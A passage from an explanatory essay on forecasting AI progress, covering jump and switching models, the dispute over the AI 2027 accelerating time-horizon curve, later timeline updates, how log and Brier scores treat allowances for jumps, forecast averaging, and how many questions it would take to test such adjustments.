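| 10% | 40 | 15.4 | 40.0 | 10% |

Doubling the weight on a jump year doubles the chance of a gain above 25. Raising the jump size from 24 to 30 has almost the same effect, but raising it to 40 does little more, since jump years can't add more than their 10% weight to that chance. The 95th percentile is much less stable, dropping from 30 to 22.6 when the weight falls from 10% to 5%, because it then lies in the gap between normal years and jump years. A forecaster who has to publish one number about the upper tail should therefore prefer the probability of passing a fixed threshold.

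The forecaster can also work backwards from a panel's estimate to the probability of a jump year. If the panel puts the chance of a gain above 25 at 4%, and she thinks a jump year would pass that level 80% of the time, the implied probability of a jump year is about 5%. This is often easier than asking people for the probability of a "jump", a word they will interpret differently.

The trend figure may need correcting as well. Adding the jump raised the average gain from 15 to 16.5. If past jumps helped to produce the 15, which is the double-counting objection, she should lower the average gain to 13.5 for a normal year and 28.5 for a jump year. The overall average is then 15 again, the median is 13.9, and the chance of a gain above 25 is still about 7%.

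### Beyond one year

A one-year mixture doesn't say what happens after a jump. One way to extend it is to let jumps arrive at random on top of a steady trend:

$$C(T)=C(0)+bT+\varepsilon+\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i.$$

Here *C* is the index, *b* is the yearly gain without jumps, ε is the ordinary scatter, *N* is the number of jumps in *T* years and $J_i$ is the size of each. A computer draws ε, *N* and each $J_i$ at random thousands of times, and the results form the forecast. With a 10% chance each year of an extra 15 points, the chance of at least one jump in five years is 41%, and the expected gain is 82.5 points instead of the 75 expected without jumps.

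This model assumes that the old rate resumes after each jump and that one jump doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful, since AI Impacts found that sharp changes in growth rate often came with jumps.

A switching model lets the rate of progress change. Its inputs are the possible rates and the yearly chance of moving from one to another. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked whether to treat new paradigms this way, as a yearly chance of changing the slope. For example, a model could start with progress at 15 points a year and include a 10% chance each year of a permanent move to 30.

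For the first year, the switching model gives exactly the same forecast as the jump model. After five years, its expected gain is about 95 points, compared with 82.5 for the jump model. The chance of gaining more than 110 points differs far more, at about 28% with switching and 3% with jumps. A forecaster who has agreed on a 10% chance for next year therefore still has to choose between the models for longer forecasts, and she will learn little from next year's data about which to choose.

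A forecaster can also let the fast rate end, or add a slow one, but each new rate needs more switching probabilities, and a model with three rates needs six. Epoch AI's index has had one clear change of rate since GPT-4, which is too little data to estimate even one of these probabilities reliably, so in practice they are guesses. It is best to use few rates and publish the forecast for several values of the switching probabilities.

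### A curve that speeds up by itself

Some forecasters instead use a curve on which progress always accelerates. The model behind *AI 2027* did this with METR's time horizon, in its 80% version. In one of its scenarios, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. The project gave no equation, but the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, derived one. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

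$$t=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

Solving for *n* gives the horizon at time *t*, starting from $H_0$:

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at $t=T_0/\alpha$. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes, a doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, so its horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. The bracket is negative after that, so the formula gives a complex number for 2030.

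The date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon, and the horizon that AI needs to reach hardly affects the forecast either. The model's forecasters were trying to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Eli Lifland thought this would need a horizon of ten years, and a colleague thought a month and a half would be enough. The table shows how long each horizon would take to reach, assuming 167 working hours in a month and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

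| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters disagreed about the target by a factor of 80, but on the accelerating curve that disagreement changes the date by only eight months. The date depends almost entirely on α, the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. If α is 5%, the curve becomes infinite after 90 months; if it is 15%, after 30. Yet the original model set α to 10% in every simulation of this scenario.

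### The critique and the reply

The forecasters gave the accelerating curve and an ordinary exponential a probability of about 40% each. The model then sped up both to allow for AI helping with research, so even the "exponential" accelerated. titotal objected that little evidence supported the particular accelerating curve they used. To show how little the data constrained forecasts, he fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 results. Both matched those results almost perfectly, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

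He also ran the model backwards and found that its formula for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had put the speed-up at 3% to 30%. In a more elaborate version of the model, the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. It did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, that was supposedly its starting point. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates and agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

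Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he found but defended their approach in a comment on his critique. They argued that nobody can yet test every important part of such a model against data, and that leaving a part out is also a guess. They still expected acceleration, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even without acceleration, they put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. In a revised model they had already posted, they treated α as uncertain and usually had the acceleration start at longer horizons.

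titotal answered that near its end the curve goes from 1,000 years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could improve an AI that much in so short a time. The revised version doesn't answer that question. A curve that reaches infinity can be a fair approximation over a few doublings, but its last stretch comes from the algebra and not from any evidence about AI.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection is fair for the parts of the model that describe future events, but it is a weaker defence of the speed-up formula, which contradicted a forecaster's own estimate of the recent past.

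### How the model has changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model that ties the time horizon to effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in software efficiency. Progress in the model can therefore slow if companies can't keep buying chips. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before that point. The old model assumed that if AI doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in compute and staff added a year, counting the compute that experiments need added another, and new estimates for other inputs accounted for the rest. The AI Futures Project says these changes to the model moved its views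 more than new evidence about AI did.

Acceleration still has a large effect. Replacing Kokotajlo's accelerating curve with an exponential, while keeping his other inputs, delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Also assuming that the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, brings the date forward to 2030. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa warns that changing the acceleration parameter alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

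Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes further by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

The factor is 2 when AI does half of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. The fraction *f* rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, never quite reaching 1, and diminishing returns slow the improvement in software. The model therefore states the cause of acceleration. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. That date depends most on how quickly capability turns into automation and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and both would have to be unfavourable to delay it beyond 2036.

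Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and its inputs are mostly educated guesses. He thinks a backtest is probably impossible, because AI did so little research before 2025. His model is easier to critique than the larger one, but it offers little help in forecasting next year's jumps, because it models automation as a smooth curve.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, that reduction alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The same model's test results had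 also contributed to the shorter doubling time, so one release brought his forecast forward in two ways.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when AI can do all the coding, which gives

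$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

or about May 2028. If uplift is really 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it is 13. That range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but it depends on people's reports of their own productivity, which METR treats as very weak evidence.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines forecasts from time horizons, revenue and uplift in a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave him nearly the same date. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and the update says its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A mixture also adds little to the tails when its component forecasts agree. This one covers uncertainty about which measure to extrapolate but has no separate component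 for a sudden new method. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a real-world forecast would need to add the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test influential forecasting models and publish how much the results depend on the models' assumptions. A physicist working in his spare time did the most detailed check of this kind on *AI 2027*.

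### Adjusting the result by judgement

The simplest way to allow for things a model leaves out is to list them, estimate the direction and rough size of each one's effect, and adjust the model's forecast by hand. In December 2025, for example, Lifland moved his AI Futures Project median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the forecast in both directions, which suits someone who distrusts a model but doesn't know which way it is wrong.

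The weakness of such adjustments is that nobody else can tell how much comes from evidence and how much from the forecaster's temperament. Lifland had also pushed the *AI 2027* model's date back, from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. But neither date has arrived, so he is basing that judgment on another forecast.

An adjustment is easier to examine if the forecaster writes it as a weighted average of forecasts. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he reduced these to 60% and 80%. He would have got the same figures by giving the model a weight of 80% and a more sceptical forecast a weight of 20%, if the sceptical forecast put the chances at 20% and 40%. A critic could then say whether she disagrees with the sceptical forecast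 or with its weight.

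## What does allowing for jumps do to calibration?

Allowing for jumps improves a forecaster's calibration if jumps are about as common as she predicts, and harms it if they are much rarer. If they are only somewhat rarer, she can do better than the consensus on one score and worse on another.

### Why the log and Brier scores disagree

Suppose the true rate of jumps is 5%, and consider again the two forecasters who put the chance at 1% and 10%. This time the 1% is a consensus forecast from a panel of people or a set of statistical models, and the 10% comes from a forecaster who allows for jumps. Neither is calibrated, since an ideal forecaster would say 5%. The natural way to compare them is by how much worse their average scores are than the ideal forecaster's.

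If the true rate is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, her average Brier penalty is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. The ideal forecaster's is $q(1-q)$. Subtracting one from the other, and doing the same for the log score, gives the expected extra loss:

$$\text{Brier: } (p-q)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log: } q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

On the Brier score, the consensus loses 0.04² = 0.0016 and the adjusted forecast loses 0.05² = 0.0025, so the adjustment makes things worse. On the log score, the losses are

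$$\text{consensus: } 0.05\ln 5+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx 0.041,$$

$$\text{adjusted: } 0.05\ln 0.5+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}\approx 0.017,$$

so the adjustment helps.

One jump makes up for the adjusted forecaster's losses in about 17 quiet cases (those without a jump) on the Brier score and about 24 on the log score. If jumps occur in 5% of cases, there are 19 quiet cases for every jump, so she loses overall on the Brier score but gains on the log score.

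The Brier loss depends only on the distance between the stated and true probabilities, and 1% is slightly closer than 10% to the true 5%. The log loss depends more on the ratio, and 1% is too low by a factor of five while 10% is too high by a factor of two. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the log score penalises errors towards more uncertainty less than errors of the same size towards less uncertainty, while the Brier score penalises both equally. A forecaster who said 9% would miss by the same four points as the consensus and have the same Brier loss, but her log loss would be only 0.011.

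The raw Brier and log losses are on different scales. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which also deals with rare events, makes them comparable by multiplying the Brier loss by a constant so that both loss curves have the same curvature at the true rate. Here the constant is about 10.5, which gives scaled Brier losses of 0.017 for the consensus and 0.026 for the adjusted forecast. After this scaling, the log score penalizes understating the chance of a jump about two and a half times as much as the Brier score does, and penalizes overstating it about a third less.

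The rate at which an adjustment starts to pay also depends on its size. If the consensus says *a* and the adjusted forecast says *b*, the break-even rate on the Brier score is halfway between them. On the log score it is

$$q^*=\frac{\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}}{\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}+\ln\frac{b}{a}}.$$

| Adjusted forecast, when the consensus says 1% | Break-even rate, log | Break-even rate, Brier |
|---|---|---|
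| 2% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 12.0% | 20.5% |

The choice of score matters little for small adjustments but a lot for large ones, especially when the consensus is close to zero. If the consensus were 0.1% instead of 1%, adjusting to 10% would improve the average log score at any event rate above 2.2%, but would improve the average Brier score only at rates above 5%.

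*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. A government that should prepare for a jump at any probability above 2% is in that position, because it would act on a forecast of 10% but not on one of 1%. A company that would cancel a contract only above 33% would keep it on either forecast, so it has little reason to prefer the log score.

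*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* notes that the log score can represent the utility of a bettor who values money logarithmically. Suppose the adjusted forecaster bets at the consensus's odds and divides all her money between the two outcomes in proportion to her probabilities. Each jump multiplies her money by ten, and each quiet case costs her 9% of her money. If one of 20 cases is a jump, she ends with about 1.6 times what she started with. If none is, which has a 36% chance of happening, she loses 85% of what she started with.

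### Scoring the mixture forecast

We can make a similar comparison between two full distributions for next year's progress. One follows the trend alone. The other is the mixture forecast from earlier, which gives a 90% chance to an ordinary year, with a gain of around 15 points on Epoch AI's index, and a 10% chance to a jump year, with a gain of around 30. For a quantity, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast curve's height at the outcome, so the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the heights.

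If the gain is 15 points, the mixture's curve has a height of 0.120 and the trend's has a height of 0.133, so the mixture scores about 0.10 lower. It never scores more than 0.105 lower, because its curve is always at least 90% as high as the trend's. If the gain is 30 points, the mixture's curve is about 13,400 times as high as the trend's, and the mixture scores about 9.5 higher. One such year offsets about 90 ordinary ones, so allowing for jumps improves the average score if more than about 1 year in 90 has such a jump.

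This result overstates the mixture's advantage, because the trend forecast has unrealistically thin tails. It puts the chance of a gain of 30 points or more at about one in 3.5 million, and hardly anyone who extends a trend believes that. A sensible trend forecaster knows that her slope could be wrong or that her test could change.

A fairer comparison replaces the normal curve for ordinary years, in both forecasts, with a Student's *t* distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation. Its fatter tails raise the chance of gaining more than 25 points in an ordinary year from 0.04% to about 0.5%. The mixture's advantage in a 30-point year falls from 9.5 to 3.3, and the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 33. If the comparison is instead with a forecaster who already gives jump years a 2% chance, the advantage falls to 1.6 and the break-even rate is about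 1 in 20.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities, the extra loss grows with the square of the error in the weight given to jumps. If jump years make up a share *w* of all years, and both parts of the mixture are right, the trend forecast's extra loss is proportional to *w*² and the mixture's to (0.1 − *w*)². The mixture therefore scores better only if *w* is above 5%, even when the trend forecast has thin tails.

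All these break-even rates are below the 10% that past jumps suggested for a jump of about this size. But that figure came largely from one episode on Epoch AI's index, which is also compatible with a rate near 1%. At 1%, the allowance would do worse in all these comparisons.

### Raising the median or thickening the tail

The mixture's log score is only slightly worse in ordinary years because the mixture barely moves the centre of the forecast. A forecaster could get the same 8% chance of a gain above 25 points by widening the whole normal curve, or by keeping its width and raising its median from 15 points to 20.8. The table compares the log scores of all three with that of the original trend forecast.

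| Change to the trend forecast | Loss in a 15-point year | Win in a 30-point year | Break-even rate of jump years | Ordinary years inside its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 10% chance of a jump year | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1.1% | 94% |
| Widen the whole curve | 0.86 | 9.4 | 8.4% | over 99% |
| Raise the median to 20.8 | 1.86 | 7.8 | 19% | 39% |

Raising the median ruins calibration in ordinary years, because about 97% of ordinary outcomes would fall below the new median instead of half. Raising it is right for someone who expects a trend break, but not for someone who thinks next year has a small chance of being exceptional.

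Thickening the upper tail makes the forecast less sharp. The mixture's 90% interval is twice as wide as the trend's, so it is less useful to a reader who has to plan for a particular number. If no jump occurs, calibration is also slightly worse, because the 90% interval contains 94% of outcomes and 55% of all outcomes fall below the median.

The AI Digest survey shows that raising every forecast can do little to improve accuracy, even in a year of fast progress. In the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the four percentage-scored benchmarks missed by an average of 10.1 points. Raising each forecast by 10 points would have reduced the average miss only to about 9.8, because two forecasts would have improved only slightly more than the other two worsened.

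A forecast's upper tail also has to stop at the highest possible benchmark score, because probability above that can't improve the forecast's result under any scoring rule. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the theoretical maximum. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered whether there was a maximum.

### What averaging does to the tails

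Before adding an allowance for jumps to a consensus forecast, a forecaster should check whether averaging has already made the forecast too wide. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if every forecast gets some weight. The average is under-confident because each forecaster knows something the others don't, and averaging their probabilities doesn't combine what they know.

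Suppose that jumps occur in 10% of years and that two forecasters each watch a different warning sign. Each sign appears in 90% of jump years and 10% of other years, independently of the other sign. A calibrated forecaster gives a jump a 50% chance when she sees her sign and a 1.2% chance when she doesn't.

| Signs that appeared | Average of the two forecasts | Actual chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
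| Both | 50% | 90% |
| One | 26% | 10% |
| Neither | 1.2% | 0.14% |

In every row, the average is closer to 50% than the actual chance is, so someone who saw only the average would hedge too much. Knowing about both signs would let them state the actual chance.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended this result to forecasts of quantities. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the percentiles, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the outcome lands in two forecasters' distributions. If both are calibrated, each percentile is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, so its variance is 1/12. Averaging the distributions also averages the percentiles, so the variance becomes

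$$\operatorname{var}\left(\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between them. Unless the forecasts are identical, this is less than 1/12. Outcomes then land near the middle of the average distribution too often, which means that the distribution is too wide.

The effect disappears as ρ approaches 1. The variance falls by a quarter if ρ is 0.5, but by only 2.5% if ρ is 0.95. Trend forecasters who use the same METR data and the same straight line are likely to have a ρ near 0.95, so averaging their forecasts adds almost no width.

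The theorem doesn't protect a consensus when all its members underestimate the same outcome, because an average can't give an outcome a higher probability than the highest any member gives it. Suppose that three trend forecasters expect gains of 12, 15 and 18 points, each with a standard deviation of 3, and that actual gains follow the mixture with a 10% chance of a jump year. The 90% interval of their average contains the gains in about 97% of ordinary years, so the consensus is underconfident about those years. But it is overconfident that no jump will happen, since it gives a gain above 25 points only a 0.3% chance when the true chance is 8%.

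Standard corrections for under-confidence can make this worse. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, suggest removing the part of the averaged forecast's variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters, and their version did better in simulations. But sometimes that disagreement is the only allowance for jumps. If nine forecasters expect the trend and a tenth is sure of a jump, averaging their distributions produces the mixture with a 10% weight on a jump year. Moving all ten distributions to the same centre would cut the chance of a gain above 25 points from 8% to about 1%. Before correcting a consensus, a forecaster should check whether the outlying forecasts are noise or come from the only people who considered a jump.

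### Are people's intervals too narrow?

Gneiting and Ranjan point out that averaging often works well in practice because the individual forecasts are too narrow. There is some evidence of this for AI. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *You should forecast the future of AI*, a set of about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for probabilities on half of them and 90% intervals on the rest.

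In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini showed that respondents were over-confident without waiting for any outcomes. One question asked what share of human participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Respondents could have given an interval as wide as 0% to 100%, but many gave intervals so narrow and so far apart that no possible outcome falls inside more than half of them. One question can't prove over-confidence, since calibrated forecasters may occasionally all miss together, but he reports the same pattern across all the questions.

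Carlini planned to send respondents yearly updates from January 2026, but no public grading of the answers seems to have appeared. The intervals in the AI Digest survey were about the right width for benchmarks, but its questions covered only one year ahead, and the minority of respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest. Carlini found that people who expected human-level AI soon and people who dismissed the technology were both overconfident, which is a reason to widen intervals in both directions, not only upward.

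Informally grading AI forecasts before their deadline tends to overstate how often they are too low. A new record can show at any time that a forecast was too low, but nobody can know that it was too high until the deadline passes. For example, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of the time horizon AI would reach that year already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

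### When people adjust a statistical forecast

For decades, companies have used judgement to adjust statistical forecasts, and they can check the results every week or month. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 product sales forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Software produced each forecast, and staff could then change it, for example because of a planned promotion. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

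An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors for the three manufacturers, as percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |

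Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but raised the mean, so a minority of them must have been far too large. Part of this contrast comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of 200 units when sales are 50 has an error of 300%, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 200 has an error of only 75%. But a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, which the choice of measure can't explain.

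When staff raised the software's sales forecast by more than usual, sales did exceed the original forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think this is because people make large changes only when they have solid information, while many small changes are just tinkering. However, the larger adjustments also tended to overshoot by more. A forecaster with a specific reason to expect a jump, such as an announced tenfold increase in training compute, should therefore adjust her forecast but suspect that her first estimate of the jump's size is too high.

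When a predicted jump fails to arrive, forecasters can always say that it is late. Fildes and colleagues tested this explanation on sales forecasts. If the staff had been right about the effect and wrong only about the month, an upward adjustment made just after a mistake should usually have been correct, but 43% of these adjustments were also in the wrong direction.

Upward adjustments doubled the retailer's mean error from about 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were choosing how much stock to hold so that shops would rarely run out, and calling that number a forecast, instead of estimating the most likely sales. Someone who raises her median for AI progress because missing a jump would be dangerous makes the same mistake. Like Tetlock and colleagues, Fildes and Goodwin recommend making the estimate first and considering the consequences of error afterwards.

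They also found that staff paid too much attention to recent data. At one company, forecasters ignored everything more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", but there was no sign that they had tested this. People who fit METR's time horizons only from 2024 onwards make the same argument with better evidence, since the faster rate on Epoch AI's index has held up in later data.

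These findings don't transfer directly to AI. Sales staff had colleagues in marketing who wanted high forecasts, whereas past forecasts of AI benchmark scores have more often been too low. The companies also adjusted a single number for the next week or month, while an allowance for jumps changes the shape of a distribution.

Economic forecasts are a closer comparison. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) reviews older studies in which judgement usually made single-number forecasts more accurate, though one found that forecasters tended to adjust too much. Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, examined full distributions for British inflation and output growth. They measured judgement as the difference between professional forecasters' distributions and those from statistical models, then tested its effect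 on the mean, spread and skew separately.

Galvão and colleagues found that judgement about the mean tended to improve forecasts at short horizons and in uncertain times. Judgement about the spread made forecasts worse at short horizons but could improve forecasts of extreme outcomes at longer ones. Judgement about skew, which is how lopsided a distribution is, generally made forecasts worse. This last result is the most discouraging for forecasters who want to allow for jumps, because adding probability only above the trend is a judgement about skew.

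They found one exception, in longer-range forecasts of output growth after the 2008–09 recession. Forecasters judged skew better than the statistical models did, because the models were slow to reflect the lower risk of another slump. The comparable situation in AI would be a known change in what drives progress, such as a new training method, that has not yet had time to affect the trend.

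## Can such adjustments be tested?

Economists could check how judgement affected inflation forecasts because they had decades of quarterly outcomes, but anyone testing an allowance for AI jumps will have far fewer cases. The most obvious test, checking who predicted the jumps that happened, gives the wrong answer.

### Judging only the jumps

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know in advance and a part that nobody can know, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The skilled forecaster predicts the knowable part, an uninformed forecaster always predicts zero, and an "extremist" always predicts the knowable part plus 2.5.

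| Forecaster | Mean error, all outcomes | Mean error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is the best forecaster on the cases that people remember but by far the worst overall. The same happens with probabilities. Suppose jumps come in 5% of quarters and one forecaster gives a jump a 90% chance every quarter. If people check only the quarters with jumps, her average log score, where lower is better, is 0.11, compared with 2.30 for a forecaster who always says 10% and 4.61 for one who always says 1%. Over all quarters, she averages 2.19, while the other two average 0.22 and 0.24 respectively.

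Milder versions of this selection also encourage exaggeration. If the true probability of a jump is *q*, and each jump counts *w* times as much as a quiet case in the grading, the forecaster gets the best expected log score by reporting

$$\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

If a forecaster believes a jump has a 5% chance of happening, and forecasts get ten times the attention when a jump happens, she has an incentive to report 34%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks the forecast while the extreme event doesn't happen, but when it does, the forecaster who exaggerated its probability gets the credit.

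Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, the best of four models let volatility change over time. In the 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility seemed better. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation a year ahead more accurately than inflation in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

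This is a reason to be wary of anyone whose reputation rests on having predicted o3 or the Navier–Stokes proof. Researchers can avoid the problem by grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, they can take every case in which someone gave a 10% chance of a jump and count how many turned out to be jumps.

### Weighting the tail fairly

People who care mostly about jumps can still give them extra weight if they score every case. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores such as the threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score:

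$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here *F(z)* is the stated probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and the next term is 1 if the outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* depends on the threshold *z*, not on the outcome, so a forecaster who exaggerates the tail gets a worse score in every year without a jump.

A simplified version uses four yes-or-no questions about whether next year's gain on Epoch AI's index will exceed 20, 25, 30 and 35 points. The table shows the sum of the four Brier scores for the earlier trend forecast, the mixture with a 10% chance of a jump year, and someone who is certain that next year is a jump year.

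| Forecast | Penalty if the gain is 15 | Penalty if the gain is 32 | Average, if one year in ten is like the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 0.002 | 2.91 | 0.29 |
| Mixture | 0.03 | 2.49 | 0.27 |
| Certain of a jump | 1.83 | 0.33 | 1.68 |

Weighting the tail doesn't add evidence, though. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the superior forecast. They can also mislead in small samples, because if no outcome lands in the tail, the forecast that gave it the least probability scores best, even if that probability was too low. On a few years of AI data, a score that covers only very large jumps would therefore usually favour the trend forecast. The log score is the better choice for the main comparison, with a tail-weighted score published beside it.

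### How many questions would settle it?

Suppose again that the consensus gives each jump a 1% chance, an adjusted forecast gives it 10%, and the true rate is 5%. The chance of seeing four or more jumps in 100 independent questions is then about 74%. If the consensus were right, it would be only 2%. Four or more jumps would therefore be good evidence that 1% is too low.

Showing that 10% is the *better* forecast takes far more data. The standard method, the Diebold–Mariano test, compares the average difference between two forecasts' scores with its standard error:

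$$t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{s},$$

where *n* is the number of questions, $\bar d$ is the average advantage of the adjusted forecast and *s* is the standard deviation of that advantage. On the log score, the adjusted forecast gains 2.30 in each jump and loses 0.095 in each quiet case. With jumps in 5% of cases, the average advantage is 0.0246 and the standard deviation is 0.523. For *t* to reach 2, the usual standard,

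$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.523}{0.0246}\right)^2\approx 1{,}800.$$

That many questions would give only about a 50% chance of success, because random variation will push *t* below 2 in half of such tests. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,600 questions.

The gap between 100 and 1,800 arises because the adjusted forecast is also wrong. It beats the consensus on the log score only if jumps occur in more than 4% of cases, so the researcher has to distinguish a true rate of 5% from 4% rather than from 1%. It would be much easier to show that a more accurate adjustment beats the consensus.

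| True rate of jumps | Adjusted forecast | Better on the log score | Questions needed for *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | Consensus of 1% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | Adjusted | about 1,800 |
| 5% | 5% | Adjusted | about 300 |
| 10% | 10% | Adjusted | about 100 |

The second row is even harder to test with the Brier score. If the true rate is 5%, the consensus scores slightly better, and a researcher would need about 7,600 questions to show that.

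### One new method moves many benchmarks

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI benchmarks aren't. The first reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming together. If a researcher asks about *m* benchmarks in the same quarter, and the correlation between any two of the answers is ρ, the questions are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

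independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent questions and a hundred are worth just under 2. However many benchmarks she adds, she can never get more than 1/ρ independent questions from a quarter.

Collecting 1,800 independent cases at two a quarter would take 225 years. If the correlation were only 0.1, it would take at least 45 years. Both figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured this correlation for jumps. They suggest that a researcher will learn more by adding different skills, such as controlling robots, than by adding another mathematics test. A trend break would further reduce the number of independent cases, because it affects many quarters in a row.

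### Testing on the past

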